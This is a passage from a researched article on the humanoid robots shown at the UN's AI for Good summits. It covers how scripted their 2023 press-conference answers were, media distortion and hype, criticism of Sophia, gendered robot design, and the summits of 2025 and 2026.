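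The evidence for prepared text is strongest for Ai-Da. Its statement about feelings opens with almost the same words it had used to The Guardian two years earlier. When Cartwright asked about its big moment, it began "Art is what we feel when we are in the moment", which repeats the word "moment" but doesn't answer the question. An interviewer for The Spectator had already complained that Ai-Da answered the questions it wanted and not the ones put to it. However, Blooloop reported that Ai-Da used an AI language model to communicate. Both may be true, since a maker can give a model prepared sentences to use in its replies.

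Desdemona used the word "playground" four times, in three of its four answers. This could be a stored catchphrase, or the output of a language model prompted to talk like a cosmic rock star. The pronunciation "aggy" slightly favours the second explanation, because anyone who had tested the line beforehand would probably have corrected it. Nadine's remark about looking forward to the summit suggests that even a robot with a language model relied partly on information someone had entered before the event.

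The ITU's description, "unscripted", is therefore probably accurate for the questions and most of what Ameca and Nadine said, but probably not for some of Ai-Da's answers. It also leaves out the makers' prompts. With those prompts and the logs of what each program received and returned, one could tell how much the makers had decided in advance.

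## Media coverage and the criticism that the displays were hype

The news agencies Reuters, AFP and AP all reported on the 2023 press conference, and outlets from Ireland to the Philippines carried their stories. The agencies drew different messages from the same robots.

### From answers to headlines

The Reuters report, which the Inquirer, a Philippine news outlet, headlined "Robots say they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans", opens with reassurance. It attributes expectations and promises to "robots" in general, but each came from a single robot. Grace said it would not replace any jobs. Ameca predicted "thousands of robots just like me" and answered the question about rebellion without actually saying no. The report omits Nadine's admission that AI would replace some jobs.

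AFP led its report in The Journal by attributing to the robots the message that they could eventually run the world better than humans. Only Sophia had said anything close to this, and it had talked about leading more efficiently. AFP also wrote that the robots "admitted" they could not yet get a proper grip on human emotions, but no robot in the article says so. The nearest quotation is Sophia's remark that humans can provide emotional intelligence, so the "yet" seems to be AFP's own.

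AP's report, in Newsday, included much the same claims about leadership, jobs and rebellion, but in a single sentence which noted that the organisers had not said how far people had scripted the robots' answers. AP quoted no robot directly. It reported that a team of writers sometimes scripts Sophia's lines, and it mentioned awkward pauses, audio problems and "stilted or inconsistent replies". The Reuters and AFP reports mentioned neither scripts nor faults. Reuters wrote that the robots' sophistication had "surprised even their inventors", but named none of them. Unlike AP and AFP, it also repeated the "world's first" claim without attribution.

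Press coverage broadened the question about rebellion. The reporter had asked whether Ameca would rebel against its creator, the man sitting beside it, but the Reuters headline referred to rebellion against humans. PC Gamer reported that the robots had promised not to "kill humans", although the closest any of them came was Ameca's assurance that it would not hit anyone.

PC Gamer also rearranged the answers. It presented Ameca's remark about lying as a follow-up to the rebellion question, although that question came last. It quoted Desdemona's speech about an "AI revolution" as a reply on regulation, but in the transcript the speech, which includes the words "My great moment is already here", answers the question about the robots' big moments. The change made Desdemona more alarming, because the robot appeared to call for revolution in response to proposed regulation, when its presenter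 had asked for its message to the planet.

### Ameca's glance

On 8 July BBC News posted a clip of the rebellion question on Twitter. In it, Ameca's eyes move up and to one side before the robot answers. The movement looked like an exasperated eye-roll, and Taylor reported in Fortune that it had prompted speculation that the robot disliked the question.

Will Jackson told Taylor by email on 10 July that Ameca's expression was only the look-away his engineers had programmed to fill the language model's two-second pause. The movement normally breaks eye contact, but in Geneva the company had used a desktop version of the robot and placed it low down, so it was still looking at the person above it when it raised its eyes. Jackson thought this was probably why people saw a "side-eye". He added that Ameca could not produce a sarcastic eye-roll.

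Jackson has an interest in how people see his robot, but his account is convincing. If he is right, Ameca turned its eyes while the model was still generating the reply, so the glance could not have expressed an attitude in that reply. His explanation is easy to check against the public recording, because the same movement should come before Ameca's answers to harmless questions.

The viewers' mistake was understandable. Engineered Arts had given Ameca a human gesture to make it look as if it was thinking, but viewers took the gesture for annoyance. The company advertises Ameca's ability to "strike an instant rapport with anybody". Journalists also saw feelings in the robot's face. Reuters described its eyes "flashing" as it denied having any reason to rebel, and PC Gamer called its expression "almost scornful" as it promised to be honest.

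Three days after the event, Taylor's article corrected the claim that the robot had rolled its eyes. The headline said the robot "did not side-eye a question about killing people", although the question had not mentioned killing.

### Claims about Sophia

AI researchers had attacked Sophia for this kind of display years before. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, responded on Twitter to a Business Insider interview with the robot. "This is to AI as prestidigitation is to real magic," he wrote, and suggested the names "Potemkin AI", after the sham villages of Russian legend, and "Wizard-of-Oz AI", after the man behind the curtain. He called Sophia "complete bullsh*t" and told the publication that it was "complicit in this scam". Business Insider reported the attack in Ghosh's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*, which ends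 by offering readers the site's latest interview with Sophia.

Sophia's Twitter account then posted that the robot was "a bit hurt". LeCun replied, as The Daily Dot quoted him, that people were being deceived into thinking an animatronic puppet was intelligent, when it had "no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says". The exchange illustrates his complaint, since a person had evidently written the tweet.

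Goertzel told Ghosh that he had never pretended the robot was close to human-level intelligence. He said that nobody, including Facebook and Google, had built such a system, and that it was unfair of LeCun to treat Facebook's narrow AI as real and Sophia's as fake. He also accused Facebook of using machine learning to manipulate voters. Ghosh thought this accusation was exaggerated, and it has no bearing on Sophia.

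His point about narrow AI is fair. Andrew Spielberg, then a PhD student at MIT, told Quartz that Sophia's main contribution was probably to make many human-like components work together, though others had built each component better. But LeCun was objecting to what people were led to believe, and the company has a poor record on that. When the television host Jimmy Fallon asked David Hanson if he was saying Sophia was "basically alive", Hanson replied, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive."

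Goertzel had given The Verge a franker defence in November 2017. He said it was "not ideal" that some people credited Sophia with human-level intelligence, but he preferred this mistake to the belief that such intelligence was impossible, because he expected it within five to ten years. He argued that an explanation of his reasoning software would mean nothing to most people, whereas "a beautiful smiling robot face" made them feel that human-level intelligence might be near. He described Hanson as an artist who spoke from the heart and saw his sculptures coming alive.

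AI has advanced so far since 2017 that Goertzel's timetable now looks much less eccentric, but this does little to support his defence of Sophia. The advances came mostly from large language models, which he was not using to write Sophia's lines then, and her smiling face would have given the audience the same feeling even if his forecast had been wrong. He also can't easily disown the false impression she gave while welcoming its effects.

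Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher then at the University of Bath, objected to Sophia's Saudi citizenship. In The Verge's *Pretending to give a robot citizenship helps no one* (2017), she called it "obviously bullshit" and asked how it affects people "if they think you can have a citizen that you can buy". She argued that if an AI system could be a legal person, a firm could pass its liabilities and taxes on to the system, much as people already use corporations to limit what they owe. She also rejected the argument that a conscious machine would deserve rights, since engineers could build one that isn't conscious.

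Goertzel replied in the later Verge interview that Saudi Arabia's decision to grant Sophia citizenship showed a wish to be more progressive. He said that rights for a robot seemed to go along with better human rights, and he mentioned the decision to let women drive. That decision came a month before Sophia's citizenship, so the robot can hardly have caused it, and The Verge cited the country's treatment of migrant workers as evidence against him. The practical damage may have been small. Hanson Robotics told Quartz that it was still waiting for formal documents and for a discussion of what citizenship meant for a robot. The title was useful for publicity, and the ITU was still using it to bill Sophia at the 2018 summit, months after Bryson's criticism.

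Beth Singler, a researcher at Cambridge, took a milder view than Bryson. She thought debates about robot rights were unavoidable because robots would one day ask for rights. She told The Verge that this required no great advance, since somebody could easily add the request to the lines a robot can say.

### The 2023 event as a stunt

PC Gamer called the press conference a "Bizarroland UN press stunt" and complained that it left unclear what the robots represented and how scripted they were. It also argued that the sinister answers were "word-mashing" by language models that reflect people's own science-fiction anxieties. The Australian financial journalist Alan Kohler also called the event a "media stunt" in *The creepy, terrifying and troubling robot press conference*.

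John Breeden, however, took the event seriously in Nextgov, and hoped it would be one of the first steps in getting people to talk about AI. But he told readers that Saudi Arabia considered Sophia to have all the rights of a normal human, and wrote that the robot "appeared to think" before it revised its answer. Breeden was a journalist with 20 years' experience of technology, so less experienced viewers probably came away with the same impression.

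These critics and defenders were all journalists. LeCun and Bryson had commented on Sophia more than five years earlier, and no AI researcher of similar standing appears to have published a criticism of the 2023 press conference.

The ITU does not seem to have answered the charge directly, but it could point to its stated aim of showing the robots' limitations as well as their capabilities. Anyone who watched the hour saw interruptions, misheard questions and an answer that stopped mid-sentence. The robots also drew attention to a summit where people discussed how to govern AI.

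The first part of this defence holds for people who watched the recording, but not for most newspaper readers. AP was the only one of the three agencies that reported the faults, and the ITU never said which robots were using a script.

The coverage gives the second part some support. AFP covered the summit's wider discussion more than the other agencies did. One of its reports, published in IBTimes UK, quotes ITU secretary-general Doreen Bogdan-Martin asking "Should we hit pause on giant AI experiments?" and whether people will control AI more than it controls them. The report then turns to robot dogs, farm machines and lifelike humanoids, and includes a photograph of Ameca. AFP's story about the press conference, published in The Journal, gives Bogdan-Martin's warnings about jobs and unrest a single sentence between answers from Sophia and Ameca.

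Reuters came closer to the subject of regulation, but its story in the Inquirer gives only half a sentence to the summit's discussion of new AI rules and the author Yuval Noah Harari's call for more regulation. The robot Ai-Da, which "echoed" him, gets a full quotation. AP, PC Gamer and Kohler said nothing about the summit's policy talks. A reader could learn that a robot favoured regulation without learning what any government or researcher in Geneva had proposed. This small sample cannot show whether the policy talks would have received more coverage without the robots, or even less.

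### Female robots and male makers

Kohler first noticed that nearly all the robots looked like attractive women and nearly all their makers were men. The exceptions he noted were one male robot and Nadia Magnenat-Thalmann, who had modelled the robot Nadine on herself. He wondered whether people find women less threatening, and suspected that the makers expected lifelike machines to sell better as replacements for carers, nurses and waiters. He complained that the media had overlooked "the misogyny and narcissism" and focused on the robots' reassurances.

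Kohler's observation about the panel is broadly right, and none of the makers appears to have replied to it. Riccio, who had worked for Hanson's company, made a similar point when he called Sophia's body a "Euro-American white male idealization" of the female form. The roles on the panel also fit the criticism, since they included a nurse, a companion for the elderly and a singer in sequins. But Kohler guessed at the makers' motives without asking them.

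Kohler proposed that governments forbid robots to look human, perhaps by requiring green or purple skin. This might reduce confusion about what the machines are but would not prevent it, because language can also make a robot seem human. Kohler was most troubled by Ameca's phrase "improve our lives", which he took to mean that the robot counted itself among humans. A language model trained on human writing will often produce "our" in such a sentence, regardless of the robot's appearance.

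### Political choreography

The philosophers Jaana Parviainen and Mark Coeckelbergh think the debate about whether Sophia deserved citizenship misses the more important question of who benefited from its appearances. In *Sophia the Robot as a Political Choreography to Advance Economic Interests* (2024), they treat the robot's performances around the world as a choreography that served economic interests. On this view, who arranged for Sophia to be on stage matters more than whether it understood a question.

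The events of 2017 fit this interpretation. The Verge noted that Saudi Arabia used Sophia's citizenship to promote a technology conference that was part of its plan to depend less on oil. Hanson Robotics also gained publicity. When The Verge asked Goertzel about the robot's fame, he replied, "What does a startup get out of having massive international publicity?" and said the answer was obvious. He argued that the attention brought funding to a small company in a field where the largest Silicon Valley companies hired most of the talent.

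In his reply, he therefore conceded the commercial purpose and defended it. He denied that Hanson ever said things only for marketing, and he may well be right, but a sincere performance can serve a company's interests just as well as a cynical one. He also described Sophia as a work of art that disturbs and enchants people, and choreographing a work of art's appearance needs no apology. Choreography is harder to excuse at a press conference, where the audience expects to learn facts.

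The UN lent these performances credibility. UN News' *Meet the robots who are making the world a better place* (2023), published shortly before the 2023 press conference, described the robots in promotional language, calling Ai-Da the first ultra-realistic robot artist and placing 4NE-1 among the world's most advanced cognitive humanoids. The headline presents the benefit to the world as established. Mika, the "chief executive" of a rum company, was also on the panel, though its connection to the Sustainable Development Goals is hard to see.

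### The summits of 2025 and 2026

The ITU continued to exhibit robots and gave them more space. The 2025 summit had 150 exhibitors, 100 of them in robotics, according to ITU's *AI for Good 2025* (2025). Many of the machines had practical uses. UN News (2025) listed an autonomous orchard robot and a self-cleaning mobile toilet. Micol Spitale of the Politecnico di Milano showed two small robots for mental health. One takes children through a standard questionnaire, which they may find less intimidating than an interview with a psychologist.

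Some of the exhibitors and organisers were now raising the critics' concerns themselves. Rob Knight, who builds robots, warned in the ITU's article that people rescued by a machine could form an extremely strong emotional bond with it, and that somebody has to manage this. Bogdan-Martin told the opening session that young people must learn "how to discern between performance and understanding", a concern similar to LeCun's criticism of Sophia. The ITU still subtitled the article "Can a robot read your mind?", although the robot it referred to only detects facial expressions and patterns of speech.

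The robots on show in 2026 were more athletic. Photographs in Xinhua's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 kicks off in Geneva* (2026) show a robot from the Chinese company AgiBot dancing and one from the Swiss firm RB Labs performing martial arts. Such displays can still mislead people about how independently a machine moves, but they give reporters no claims about jobs or government to quote. The advisory for journalists, ITU (2026), lists humanoids among more than 200 demonstrations and offers a media tour of the halls, but does not announce another press conference with robots.

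The summit was still visibly commercial. Xinhua's pictures show visitors playing with a robot dog made by China Mobile, which the advisory names as one of the summit's top sponsors. Marianna Richardson, who attended for an interfaith organisation, wrote in *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland* that the summit was more of an opportunity for companies, academics and countries "to show off" than the UN's separate meeting on AI policy was.

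That meeting, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, took place on 6 and 7 July, just before the summit's main programme. The UN General Assembly had convened it, and every member state could take part. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Governance now had its own event and no longer depended on robots to attract attention. Xinhua's captions don't mention the dialogue, but the headline of Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) gives the governance debate as much prominence as the summit.

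The ITU also announced a group to work on keeping AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) trustworthy and accountable. Researchers now use tests and incident reports to study whether such systems disobey, rather than asking the machine. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) described a UN scientific report, based on one actual incident, that warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic harm.
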